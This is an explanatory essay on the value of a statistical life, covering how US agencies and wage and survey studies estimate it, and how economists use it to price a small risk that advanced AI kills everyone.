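# Pricing the risk of an AI catastrophe with the value of a statistical life

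## What the value of a statistical life measures

Many AI researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone. If they are right, a developer that builds and releases a more capable system may add a small risk of death to every person alive. Economists' standard figure for putting a monetary value on such risks is the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death, expressed per expected death. US regulators have used it since the mid-1980s to judge whether a rule that prevents deaths is worth its cost, and economists have since applied it to catastrophes, including those caused by AI.

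*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a web page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the usual example. In it, 100,000 people each say how much they would pay to reduce their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, and the average answer is $100. That reduction would prevent one death in the group on average, and the group would pay a total of 100,000 × $100, or $10 million, for it. This total is the VSL. Dividing one person's $100 by the 0.00001 reduction in risk gives the same figure.

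Multiplying a person's VSL by the size of a risk gives a price for that risk. For someone with a VSL of $10 million, a one-time risk of 1 in a million comes to $10, and one of 1 in 100,000 comes to $100. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this to a much larger risk. A 1% chance of one death comes to $100,000, which is more than US output per head of about $86,000. This comparison calls for some caution, because 1% is ten times the largest annual risk reduction that EPA's rules bring about, which is 1 in 1,000. People cannot pay more than they have, so the price per unit of risk cannot stay fixed as the risk grows, as a later section discusses.

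### A trade between wealth and survival

A short model of choice lies behind the example. Let p be the probability that a person dies in some period, so that 1 − p is the probability of surviving it. Let w be the wealth the person can spend if alive. The function u(w), utility, measures how good life with that wealth is by the person's own preferences, and u′(w), marginal utility, is the amount that one more dollar adds to it. Set the utility of being dead to zero. The person's expected utility is then

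EU = (1 − p) · u(w) + p · 0 = (1 − p) · u(w).

Now raise the risk by a tiny amount, dp. The person loses u(w) · dp in expected utility. Suppose someone hands over dw extra dollars at the same time. These add (1 − p) · u′(w) · dw, because the money is of use only if the person lives to spend it. The person is exactly as well off as before when gain and loss are equal:

(1 − p) · u′(w) · dw = u(w) · dp.

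Dividing through gives the number of dollars per unit of risk, which is the VSL:

VSL = dw/dp = u(w) / [(1 − p) · u′(w)].

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari (2023) also holds expected utility constant and writes the result as u/u′, which is what the full expression reduces to when the starting risk is close to zero. The slides are dated 2023 but discuss a 2025 paper.

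Suppose that life at a person's present wealth has a utility of 100, that one more dollar adds 0.00001, and that the starting risk of death is negligible. An added risk of 1 in 100,000 lowers expected utility by 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001. A payment of $100 raises it by the same amount, so the person needs $100 to accept the risk. The formula gives a VSL of 100 / 0.00001 = $10 million.

The $100 is the compensating payment that leaves a person exactly as well off, by their own preferences, with the added risk as without it. For a reduction in risk, the same slope gives willingness to pay, the most the person would give up for it. For changes this small, the two sums are nearly equal. Regulators depend on that near-equality because most of their evidence comes from workers who take extra pay for extra danger, but they apply it to people who would pay to reduce their risk.

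Utility has no natural unit, but the formula does not need one, because doubling every utility doubles both the numerator and the denominator. The formula uses the difference in utility between living and dying. Setting the utility of death to zero is only a convention for expressing that difference, but life must then have positive utility for the person to prefer it to death.

Wealth matters much more. A richer person has somewhat more to lose by dying (a higher u(w)) and loses less utility by giving up a dollar (a lower u′(w)), and both raise the VSL. Every VSL therefore reflects a particular level of income, even when an agency applies one average to everyone.

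At everyday levels of risk, the term 1 − p barely changes the VSL. But it doubles the VSL for a person who already faces a one-in-two chance of death, and the VSL rises without limit as p approaches one, because money is worth very little to someone who will almost surely not live to spend it. In this model, no payment compensates for certain death.

### The figures that US agencies use

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose current values took effect on March 20, 2026, puts the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026), for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives a similar central figure of $14.1 million for risks that change in 2026, with low and high estimates of $6.6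 million and $21.5 million. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024), an appendix to the agency's guidelines for economic analysis, recommends a lower value of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars.

| Agency | Central VSL | Price level | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 dollars | Method of 2013, carried forward with prices and real incomes |
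| HHS (Kearsley) | $14.1 million | 2025 dollars | Literature review with 2013 values, carried forward with prices and real incomes |
| EPA | $10.7 million | 2022 dollars | 26 estimates from studies of 1974 to 1991, carried forward with prices |

The gap comes more from how the agencies update their figures than from any disagreement about how much safety people want. Transportation and HHS raise their figures as real incomes grow. HHS assumes an income elasticity of the VSL of 1.0, so a 1% rise in income raises the VSL by 1%, which brings its central figure to $15.6 million by 2035. EPA adjusts its central estimate only for inflation and accounts for income growth in a separate step, using elasticities of 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0. EPA also concedes that its studies are old enough to reflect outdated preferences.

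The spread of the estimates behind the averages is more troubling. The 26 estimates behind EPA's figure run from $1.34 million to $30.23 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million around the fitted mean. The $10 million that Jones and others use for AI is a round number from the middle of these estimates. Any figure calculated by simply multiplying the VSL by a risk would be 40% higher with the $14 million that two departments now use.

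These figures come from agency guidance, and the duty to use something like them comes mostly from presidential orders rather than statutes. The main one is Executive Order 12866, which requires a formal benefit-cost analysis of rules with an economic impact of $100 million or more. According to EPA, the Safe Drinking Water Act is the only federal environmental statute that explicitly calls for such an analysis, and the air quality standards provisions of the Clean Air Act prohibit it. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) traces the practice to executive orders of the Carter and Reagan administrations and stresses how far it is from the factors that Congress wrote into the Clean Air Act. A federal rule on AI with a large enough impact would presumably fall under Executive Order 12866, though a later president could revoke that order.

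Nobody receives the VSL as a payment. A policy passes a benefit-cost test if the people who gain from it could in principle compensate those who lose and still be better off. The test doesn't require them to pay that compensation, and it doesn't take into account who gains and who loses. A VSL of $14 million in a regulatory analysis is a figure used in that calculation, and it gives people exposed to the risk no claim on anyone.

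### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In a January 2026 rule on emissions from combustion turbines, EPA stopped putting money values on the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles (PM2.5, particles of 2.5 micrometers or less). According to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, the agency said its past practice had given the public a "false sense of precision". The institute replies that the methods had passed peer review and that the agency had used them for decades. Health Policy Watch reports that EPA intends to resume valuing these benefits once it has enough confidence in its modeling.

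Critics said that EPA had set the value of a life at zero. Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life* quotes the Stanford economist Marshall Burke to that effect, along with EPA's reply that declining to put a dollar figure on health effects does not mean ignoring them. Taken literally, the charge is wrong, because EPA's stated doubts concern the effects of pollution at today's lower levels, and EPA still recommends the old default of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars on its public VSL page, which it updated eleven days after the turbine rule came out. But the critics are right about the practical effect, because comparing costs and benefits in dollars leaves out any benefit without a dollar value unless someone considers it separately. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, promised that the agency would keep considering lives saved, yet the turbine rule, as Health Policy Watch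 notes, has no analysis of health benefits.

EPA said the pollution figures were too uncertain to publish, and an official could make that argument far more easily about the risk of extinction from AI. Researchers have measured the link between fine particles and deaths for decades, but nobody has a comparable record for the probability that AI kills everyone.

The dispute at the Consumer Product Safety Commission was over whether to use a higher VSL for children than for adults. The commission's 2024 guidance had set the VSL for people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure, for use in sensitivity analysis. The commission withdrew that guidance on February 24, 2026, in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), and went back to a single VSL for all ages. It called the evidence slim (a handful of surveys, half of them from outside the United States) and objected that the value of reducing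 a person's risk would halve on their eighteenth birthday. It also cited Executive Order 14215 of February 2025, under which the commission, an independent agency, now has to follow the guidance of the White House budget office.

Other departments still use the VSL officially, and Transportation and HHS both published higher figures in March 2026. But agencies under both parties had assumed that a major rule to prevent deaths would come with a dollar value for those deaths, and that assumption is now less secure.

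### From a life to a year of life

Some policies, and most models of AI risk, need a price for a year of life. The simplest method is to divide the VSL by the remaining years of life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) takes a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old who may live another 40 years, which gives $250,000 a year. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000 a year. The life-year ratio, written v, is the value of a year of life divided by annual consumption per person: $250,000 / $40,000 = 6.25, which Jones rounds to 6.

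In the notation of the model above, with c for a year's consumption,

v = u(c) / [u′(c) · c].

The ratio u(c)/u′(c) is the dollar value of a year of life, which is the VSL formula applied to one year at negligible risk. Dividing it by c gives v, the same value measured in years of consumption. If v is 6, a person would give up about 6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing that year. If utility rose in proportion to consumption, v would equal one, and a year would be worth just what a person spends in it. v is higher than one because the first dollars of the year, which keep a person fed and housed, matter far more than the last ones. In the denominator, u′(c)c, every dollar is counted at the low value of the last one, while u(c) includes the full value of the earlier dollars.

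The 6 depends on how future years are weighted. Jones divides by 40 years, weighted equally, whereas HHS gives later years less weight. By Kearsley's calculation, a 40-year-old has 40.7 years left on average, but discounting reduces this to 23.1 years at 3% a year and 13.7 at 7%. Dividing $14.1 million by the discounted totals gives $611,000 and $1,030,000 per year of life. W. Kip Viscusi, a leading figure in this research, estimates $600,000 to $800,000 from the labor market at 3%, according to the abstract of his forthcoming paper, which Solum (2026) reprints in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*.

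If we keep Jones's figures of $10 million and $40,000 and change only the divisor to 23.1, the value of a year of life is about $433,000. Dividing that by $40,000 raises v from 6 to nearly 11. In a model that weighs AI's benefits against the risk of extinction, a higher v justifies more caution, so the choice of divisor matters a lot, even though papers usually cover it in a single sentence.

The EPA declines to recommend any value per life-year. Dividing a VSL by remaining years assumes that the VSL is the sum of the discounted values of those years and that every year is worth the same, and some empirical studies contradict such assumptions. If they held, the VSL would fall steadily with age. Several wage studies find that it rises, peaks around the average age and then declines, while others find no clear pattern. The ratio of 6 is best read as a reasonable calibration for a model of an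 average American, and nobody has observed it directly.

### Statistical and identified lives

The life is "statistical" because people make the trade without knowing who will die, or whether anyone will. In EPA's example, 100,000 people each face an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of death. If the risks are independent, there is about a 37% chance that nobody in the group dies of the hazard, about a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and about a 26% chance that two or more do. The average is one death. The $10 million is the sum of small payments from 100,000 people who each expect to survive.

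An identified life is that of a particular person in known danger, such as a miner trapped underground. Few people would want the rescuers to stop digging when the bill reached $10 million. This doesn't contradict a VSL of $10 million, which, as EPA states explicitly, does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. In a 2010 white paper, the agency proposed replacing the term with "value of mortality risk", expressed in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of death. The $10 million would then become $10, which sounds much less like the price of a human being. EPA's 2024 guidelines still use the old term.

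The VSL does not measure a person's worth or the compensation a court would award a family after a death, which follows separate rules. If each of the 100,000 people exposed receives $100 in advance, each has been paid a fair price for the risk by their own preferences, but the one who then dies will have received only $100.

Extinction fits the distinction awkwardly. A one-time extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 gives the same group of 100,000 people the same single expected death, so the VSL assigns it the same $10 million. But the possible outcomes are different, since almost certainly nobody dies, and otherwise everybody does. People facing an ordinary hazard don't know who the victims will be, whereas people facing extinction know it would kill everyone and don't know only whether it will happen.

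People may not dislike all risks of death equally. EPA lists eight features that affect how people perceive a risk, including whether it is voluntary, controllable, catastrophic, man-made or new. The danger in a construction job is usually familiar, partly under the worker's control, and accepted for pay. An AI catastrophe would be new, and most people exposed to the risk would not have chosen it and could not control it. People might demand more money to accept such a risk, but the studies that EPA reviews disagree on both the size and the direction of these effects. The agency's science advisers endorsed adjustments only for the timing of a risk and for growth in income, and left everything else to sensitivity checks. Applying the ordinary figure to AI without adjustment is therefore an assumption, and the evidence does not show whether that figure is too high or too low.

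One omission clearly makes the VSL too low. The VSL covers only a person's own risk, and many studies find that people will pay more when a measure also protects others. This matters more than usual for extinction, which would kill everyone a person cares about. If a parent would want $100 to face a 1-in-100,000 risk alone, that figure leaves out what the parent would pay to protect their children from the same risk.

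## How pay for dangerous jobs yields the figure

Most US estimates of the VSL come from wages. The idea behind them dates back at least to Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), which argues that jobs with bad features, such as hard or dirty work, have to pay more than pleasant jobs to attract equally able people. Economists call the extra pay a compensating wage differential. The part paid for a higher risk of death is the wage-risk premium.

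Smith thought that hazards did not raise pay if people expected to escape them by courage and skill, but that wages rose in unhealthy trades, where those qualities are no help.

The economists Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen measured the wage premium for dangerous work in a 1976 study. They matched a 1967 survey of wages with insurers' records of deaths in 37 dangerous occupations, where the added risk of death was about 1 in 1,000 a year. Workers in these occupations received about $200,000 in extra pay per expected death, or just under $2 million at today's prices.

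Thaler and Rosen also explained what such a number represents. Making a workplace safer costs money, so an employer that leaves a hazard in place can afford higher wages. Workers differ in how much extra pay they want for accepting the hazard, and each chooses the combination of pay and risk that suits them best, so the people who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs. The premium is the extra pay employers need to offer to fill those jobs, and many people in safer work would have wanted more to take them.

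### From a wage to a VSL

Suppose two warehouse jobs are alike except that one carries an added risk of death of 4 in 100,000 a year and pays $400 a year more. If 100,000 people work in the riskier job, they receive $40 million a year in extra pay, and on average four more of them die each year. That is $10 million per additional expected death. Dividing a single worker's extra pay by the added risk, $400 / 0.00004, gives the same figure.

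Real jobs are never alike in everything else, so economists use a regression, a statistical method that estimates how pay varies with one feature of a job while holding the others fixed. The usual equation is

ln(wageᵢ) = β₀ + β₁ · fatality rateᵢ + β₂ · injury rateᵢ + β₃ · Xᵢ + εᵢ.

Here i labels the worker, and the two rates are yearly figures for that worker's kind of job. X stands for the worker's education, experience, region, union membership and other traits of the person and the job, and ε for everything else that affects pay. The left side is the logarithm of the hourly wage, so β₁ is roughly the proportional rise in pay that goes with one more death per 100,000 workers a year. To turn it into a VSL, multiply by the average wage to get dollars per hour, by 2,000 to get dollars per full-time year, and by 100,000 to get dollars per expected death:

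VSL = β₁ × average hourly wage × 2,000 × 100,000.

With an average wage of $25 and a β₁ of 0.002, this gives 0.002 × $25 × 2,000 × 100,000 = $10 million. The warehouse premium of $400 a year fits these numbers, because it is 20 cents an hour, or 0.8% of the wage, for four extra deaths per 100,000.

The small size of β₁ is a serious weakness of the method, because an error of 0.001 changes the VSL by $5 million and wages vary for many reasons unrelated to danger. Injuries are an obvious source of error. Jobs that kill more workers usually injure more of them too, so an equation that omits injuries attributes the extra pay for injury risk to the risk of death. *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi, 2017) collected 68 studies, of which just under half include an injury rate and only 27% include the benefits that injured workers or their families can claim.

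Poor records of deaths push the estimate the other way. If researchers assign many workers the wrong risk, the estimated link between risk and pay, β₁, shrinks toward zero. Early studies often used voluntary reports from a sample of firms. The better US source is the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which counts every death at work and checks each one against several records. In recent years it has recorded about 3.5 deaths a year per 100,000 full-time workers, and around 100 per 100,000 among loggers. The wage evidence therefore covers yearly risks of up to about 1 in 1,000.

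### What the wage studies find

The 68 studies contain 1,025 estimates, mostly from the United States. The average estimate is $12.0 million in 2015 dollars, and the median is $9.7 million. One estimate in twenty is above $35.7 million, and one in twenty is below −$1.7 million. Taken literally, a negative estimate would mean that workers accept lower pay for a more dangerous job. The source of the data on deaths makes a large difference. Among US estimates, the median is $11.1 million for those that use the census and $4.0 million for those that don't.

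Negative estimates are statistical noise, but a researcher who gets one may decide that something went wrong and leave it out. Estimates that are too high by the same amount look plausible and get published. This publication bias hardly affects precise studies, because they seldom produce a negative VSL by chance, but imprecise studies get published mainly when their estimates are too high. Published VSL estimates therefore rise with the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's imprecision. The standard correction fits a line relating the VSL estimates to their standard errors and takes the value at a standard error of zero.

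Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, found that correcting for publication selection bias cuts the average wage-based VSL by 70 to 80%. Viscusi objects that they used only one preferred estimate from each study. Authors may choose their preferred estimate partly because it resembles earlier results, which adds a second layer of selection. None of the 68 preferred estimates in Viscusi's own collection is negative. He therefore ran the correction on both the preferred estimates and the full set.

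| Viscusi's sample (2015 dollars) | Average before correction | Corrected, no controls | Corrected, preferred controls | Corrected, US studies with census data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,025 estimates | $12.0 million | $0.14 million | $8.1 million | $11.4 million |
| One preferred estimate per study | $12.2 million | $0.08 million | $3.5 million | $4.4 million |

The controls account for features such as income, country and the quality of the data. Viscusi has a sound reason for including them, since a group of workers that really has a high VSL may also produce a noisier estimate, and the simple correction would mistake that for bias. With the controls, the link between the VSL and the standard error falls by four-fifths in the full set. But the result depends heavily on how much of the link one attributes to real differences between workers. Viscusi's 95% confidence interval for his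 US figure of $11.4 million runs only from $10.8 million to $11.9 million. This understates the uncertainty, since switching to the preferred estimates alone gives $4.4 million.

The VSL estimate matters for AI risk because Jones's life-year ratio of about 6 is based on a VSL of $10 million. With a VSL of $4.4 million and everything else unchanged, the ratio would be less than 3.

The newest large review comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. EAERE's launch notice, *Evaluating the economic benefits of environmental policies that save lives* (2025), calls it the largest meta-analysis of VSL studies ever attempted. The OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* pools 2,449 estimates from 156 studies published since 2009, including surveys and studies of what consumers pay for safer products.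 The average for the United States is $7.2 million in 2022 dollars, with a 95% confidence interval of $5.4 million to $8.9 million.

The OECD makes no correction for publication bias. It argues that the usual test needs standard errors, which studies often don't report, and that the test doesn't show why the bias arises. It also says it knows of no official guidance that recommends a correction, but this is a weak reason because the OECD writes such guidance itself. The OECD did search for unpublished work and keep negative estimates, which should help, but neither step can recover results that researchers never wrote up.

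Its data also complicate Viscusi's case for the census. Among the newer studies of real choices, the average VSL is $5.3 million in those that use the census and $9.9 million in the rest, the reverse of his pattern. The comparison is crude, since the second group includes studies from other countries, but it is a reason to doubt that better data always raise the VSL.

Other recent US reviews give broadly similar figures. The economist Spencer Banzhaf combined earlier meta-analyses in a 2022 study and got $8 million in 2019 dollars, with a 90% interval of $2.4 million to $14.0 million, as cited in OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*. That width seems about right for what the wage evidence can support. *A two-stage random-effects estimator for meta-analyses of the value per statistical life* (Newbold, Dockins and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for pooling studies that report very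 different numbers of estimates and tests it on simulated data.

### Asking people directly

Surveys can estimate the figure without labor market data. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a reduction in risk and ask what people would pay for it. In a choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in price and safety. Surveys can cover risks to children and retired people, and hazards that no job involves, but respondents don't have to pay what they say they would.

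In the OECD's newer data from all countries, the value of a statistical life averages $5.1 million in surveys and $5.7 million in studies of real choices. These averages are close partly because the second combines a high figure for wages, $8.4 million, with a low one for consumer purchases, $3.5 million. The OECD does not know why those two differ so much. The survey methods also differ, with choice experiments averaging $6.5 million and contingent valuation $4.2 million.

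Publication bias also affects survey estimates. Masterman and Viscusi (2020), in *Publication Selection Biases in Stated Preference Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, attribute about 90% of the average published survey estimate to it, and suggest that researchers may use high US figures as a guide to what is reasonable. If so, agreement between survey and wage estimates is weaker confirmation than it seems.

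People also respond too little to the size of the risk. If someone would pay $100 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000, in theory they should pay close to $200 to avoid one of 2 in 100,000. Many people's answers rise by much less, and the OECD confirms that the survey-based VSL falls steeply as the risk reduction grows. Someone who would pay $150 to avoid the larger risk has a VSL of $10 million by the first answer and $7.5 million by the second. The results of a survey about AI catastrophe could likewise depend on which probability the researcher put in the question.

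### Rich and poor countries

Few poor countries have good wage studies, so analysts usually take a VSL from a rich country and adjust it for income. The rule is

VSL in country B = VSL in country A × (income in B / income in A)^η,

where η is the income elasticity of the VSL. The table starts from $10 million at US output per head of about $86,000 and applies three elasticities.

| Income per head | η = 0.5 | η = 1.0 | η = 1.5 |
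|---|---|---|---|
| $86,000 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $8,600 | $3.2 million | $1 million | $320,000 |
| $860 | $1 million | $100,000 | $10,000 |

For the poorest group, the VSL varies by a factor of 100 depending on the income elasticity. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2002) reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) accepts similar figures for growth in US incomes but calls them "nonsensical" for much poorer populations. At an elasticity of 0.5, the table implies that a person who lives on $860 a year would give up $1,000, more than a year's income, to remove a one-time 1 in 1,000 risk of death.

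An elasticity of 1.5 over the same income range is hard to believe because it makes the VSL too low. A VSL of $10,000 spread over 40 years values a year of life at $250, less than a third of what the person lives on. In the previous section's model, life at that income would then be barely better than death.

The elasticity may fall as people grow richer. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) used surveys from many countries to estimate it at about 0.55 for richer countries and 1.0 for poorer ones. The OECD's own estimates are mostly at or slightly above 1, so its *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* uses 1 as the default and advises analysts to test 0.5 within rich countries and 1.5 within poorer ones. Its recommended VSLs, in 2022 dollars, are $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union and $2.7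 million for the world as a whole, weighted by population. These figures are for analyzing policies, and a later section takes up the separate question of whether anyone should pay poorer people less.

Models of AI require a different elasticity, one that describes how the VSL changes over time within a country, because they estimate how much people would value survival after AI has made them richer. The evidence on this is thin and inconsistent. Costa and Kahn's study of US wages from 1940 to 1980 implies an elasticity of 1.5 to 2.0, according to the OECD's review. Surveys in China in 2005 and 2016 found that the VSL had risen 25-fold, which implies an elasticity of about 3 if income explains the whole increase. For Taiwan, a simple comparison of wages between 1982 and 1997 gives 2 to 5, but the estimate drops to between 0.65 and 0.91 when researchers account for workers choosing their own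 combination of pay and risk. People may also come to care more about safety for reasons unrelated to income.

The elasticity carries information about the curvature of utility, γ, which those models depend on. Since the VSL is u/u′, it changes with consumption through both terms. A 1% rise in consumption raises the utility of being alive by 1/v percent, where v is the life-year ratio, and lowers the value of an extra dollar by γ percent. As Lashkari shows, this gives

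income elasticity of the VSL = γ + 1/v.

If v is 6, an elasticity between 0.5 and 1 implies a γ between about 0.3 and 0.8. A γ of 1 or more therefore implies an elasticity above 1, which is higher than most cross-country estimates for rich countries but in line with some estimates over time.

### From the worker to the bystander

A wage-based VSL assumes that workers know the risks of their jobs, could take other jobs, receive pay for the danger, and face small risks that are independent of one another. None of these assumptions holds for a bystander exposed to AI risk, who has no employer or contract and cannot leave. Some of these failures only mean that the bystander's price cannot be observed in a market, but others suggest that the price itself would be different.

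Workers' ignorance of the risk is mostly a measurement problem. Roofers know from experience that people fall off roofs, but the regression uses official death rates, which may differ from what workers believe. If workers in the warehouse example believed that the added risk was 2 in 100,000 when it was really 4, their $400 would reflect a VSL of $20 million, but the economist would report $10 million. AI has no official death rate, and Lashkari lists overconfidence and the framing of questions among the biases that could distort even experts' forecasts of the risk. An analyst can still multiply a borrowed VSL by a best guess of the probability, but that guess is the least reliable part of the calculation.

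Wage-based figures should be too low for a risk that nobody can avoid, because dangerous jobs tend to go to the workers who ask the least extra pay for the danger. Suppose one worker would accept the warehouse risk for $400 and another would want $1,200. An employer who needs one person can fill the job for $400, which gives a VSL of $10 million. If the risk falls on both of them, the average payment needed to compensate them is $800, and the VSL doubles to $20 million. The evidence for this effect is mixed, however. The OECD finds lower VSLs in samples of all employees than in samples from particular sectors or occupations, where one would expect more people who tolerate danger and therefore lower VSLs.

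Pay for danger also depends on a worker's bargaining position. In Viscusi's analysis, estimates from samples of nonwhite workers are about $11 million lower than others, which implies little or no extra pay for fatal risk. Viscusi's explanation is that these workers face a different set of job offers, with less extra pay for the same danger, so the low estimates don't show that they put no value on their own lives. Low pay for risk is good evidence of people's preferences only if they could have held out for more. Bystanders are the extreme case, because an AI developer does not have to recruit the people it exposes. It pays them no premium, so a regression run on bystanders would return a VSL of zero.

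The size of the risk and the independence of deaths matter most for extinction. A one-time extinction risk of 1% is 250 times the added yearly risk in the warehouse and ten times the yearly risk in Thaler and Rosen's dangerous occupations. A worker can also reconsider each year, and if the worker dies, the family usually survives and may receive benefits. Workers with better death benefits tend to accept smaller wage premiums. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive benefits, so a wage-based figure probably understates the compensation people would want, even for the same individual risk.

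### The precedent of pollution

The best defense of using wage-based figures for AI risk is that regulators have long applied them to people who never agreed to the risk they face. Viscusi notes that labor-market estimates are the principal basis for valuing deaths in a broad range of rules, including environmental ones. A child who lives downwind of a power plant has no contract with the plant and isn't compensated for breathing its soot. If a figure taken from roofers and loggers is acceptable for valuing that child's risk, an objection to using it for AI needs grounds other than lack of consent.

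The OECD's results give this some support. It compared job risks with environmental, health, transport and disaster risks and found no difference robust enough to justify an adjustment, except possibly for cancer. But the comparison is very imprecise for human-caused disasters, such as nuclear accidents, which are the category closest to AI. In one of the OECD's main models, the VSL for these disasters is $2.0 million higher than for job risks, with a 95% confidence interval from $4.5 million lower to $8.6 million higher, so the data cannot rule out a disaster premium as large as the VSL itself.

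EPA's retreat from putting dollar values on cleaner air weakens the precedent for applying wage data to involuntary risks. In an email that Newsday quotes, Viscusi says the rules at issue account for "a dominant share of the mortality benefits" of recent EPA regulations. But the agency's doubts are about the effects of pollution, not about the use of wage data.

Pollution is like AI in that it exposes people to a risk they did not choose and receive nothing for, and regulators still price that risk. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because polluted air usually adds only a small risk to each person, and most people survive it.

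## The price of a small chance that everyone dies

To price a risk that many people share, an analyst multiplies each person's added probability of death by that person's VSL and adds up the results:

total price = Σᵢ Δpᵢ × VSLᵢ.

Here i labels the people exposed, and Δpᵢ is the amount by which the hazard raises person i's probability of dying. For most hazards Δp differs a lot from person to person. A leak of toxic gas endangers a factory's neighbors and nobody on another continent. Extinction kills everyone, so an action that adds an extinction risk of δ adds the same δ to every person's risk of death. If everyone also has the same VSL, the formula reduces to

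total price = N × δ × VSL,

where N is the number of people. The table applies it to about 340 million Americans at $10 million each.

| Added one-time extinction risk (δ) | Expected American deaths | Price per person | Total for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 340 | $10 | $3.4 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,400 | $100 | $34 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | $1,000 | $340 billion |
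| 1 in 1,000 | 340,000 | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | 3.4 million | $100,000 | $34 trillion |

Even at the smallest risk in the table, 1 in a million, the total price is 34 times the threshold for a formal benefit-cost analysis under Executive Order 12866. At 1 in 100, it exceeds a year of US output, which is about $29 trillion. The table uses the same price per unit of risk throughout, an assumption the next section examines.

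### Counting the rest of the world

An AI that killed every American would also kill almost eight billion other people. A US analysis that counted only Americans would leave out 96% of the deaths.

The total for the world depends on the VSL used for people outside the United States. Since it is unclear from the evidence how fast the VSL rises with income, the next table shows totals for several income elasticities. They start from a VSL of $10 million at US output per head of about $86,000 and use a rough breakdown of the world's 8.2 billion people: 1.4 billion in countries with output of $50,000 a head, 2.8 billion at $11,000, 3.3 billion at $2,500 and 700 million at $800. One row instead uses the OECD's recommended world average VSL of $2.7 million.

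| VSL used | Average VSL | δ = 1 in a million | δ = 1 in 10,000 | δ = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million for everyone | $10 million | $82 billion | $8.2 trillion | $820 trillion |
| Scaled to income, elasticity 0.5 | $3.3 million | $27 billion | $2.7 trillion | $270 trillion |
| OECD world average | $2.7 million | $22 billion | $2.2 trillion | $220 trillion |
| Scaled to income, elasticity 1.0 | $1.6 million | $13 billion | $1.3 trillion | $130 trillion |
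| Scaled to income, elasticity 1.5 | $0.9 million | $7.7 billion | $770 billion | $77 trillion |

The highest total is more than ten times the lowest, for the same deaths and the same probability.

An elasticity of 1 makes everyone's VSL the same multiple of their annual income, $10 million / $86,000, or about 116. The world total is then δ × 116 × annual world output, however that output is distributed. A 1% extinction risk therefore costs a little over one year of world output.

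These incomes are converted at market exchange rates, which understate what people in poor countries can buy. Adjusted for purchasing power, average output per head is roughly $25,000 rather than about $13,000. With an elasticity of 1, this adjustment almost doubles the price of a 1-in-a-million risk, from $13 billion to about $24 billion, which is close to the figure from the OECD's average.

Scaling the VSL by income also changes how much each group's deaths contribute to the total. With the same VSL for everyone, Americans account for 4% of the total, which is their share of the world's population. With an income elasticity of 1 at market exchange rates, they account for about 27%, while the poorest 700 million people, almost 9% of the population, account for 0.5%.

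The case for scaling by income is that the VSL describes trades people would actually make, and people in the poorest countries could not pay prices based on $10 million. A uniform $10 million can still express the judgment that every death counts equally, but that is an ethical judgment and needs its own defense.

### Particle accelerators and asteroids

This calculation is older than the debate about AI. Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, applied it to a particle accelerator in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. The accelerator, on Long Island, smashes heavy atomic nuclei together, and some people feared that the collisions might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. For a risk this small, Posner cut the value of a life from the ordinary VSL to $50,000, because he thought people care far less about very small risks than simple multiplication implies.

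Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, objected to cutting the value of a life to $50,000 and redid the calculation with an unadjusted $5 million, which raises the expected harm a hundredfold. With six billion people, roughly the population at the time, and a one-time extinction risk of 1 in 10 million, chosen here for illustration, the expected harm is $30 million at $50,000 a life and $3 billion at $5 million. The benefit of an experiment worth $100 million to science would exceed the expected harm only at the lower value.

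Both men had to guess their numbers because the wage studies cover far larger risks than this one. Posner's guess deserves some suspicion, though, because it counts a person's failure to notice a risk as a willingness to bear it.

Johnson wrote mainly about the lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, a 17-mile machine under the French-Swiss border that critics said might create a black hole. When he wrote, no court had ruled on the merits, and a federal court in Hawaii had dismissed one suit for lack of jurisdiction. He expected courts to face other doomsday cases, and he listed artificially intelligent machines among the likely causes.

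He also saw a problem with the evidence, which arises with AI too. Every potential expert witness had a personal stake, either in a career in physics or in not being killed by a black hole. Johnson therefore suggested that courts examine how a claim of safety could be wrong because of defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, or bias.

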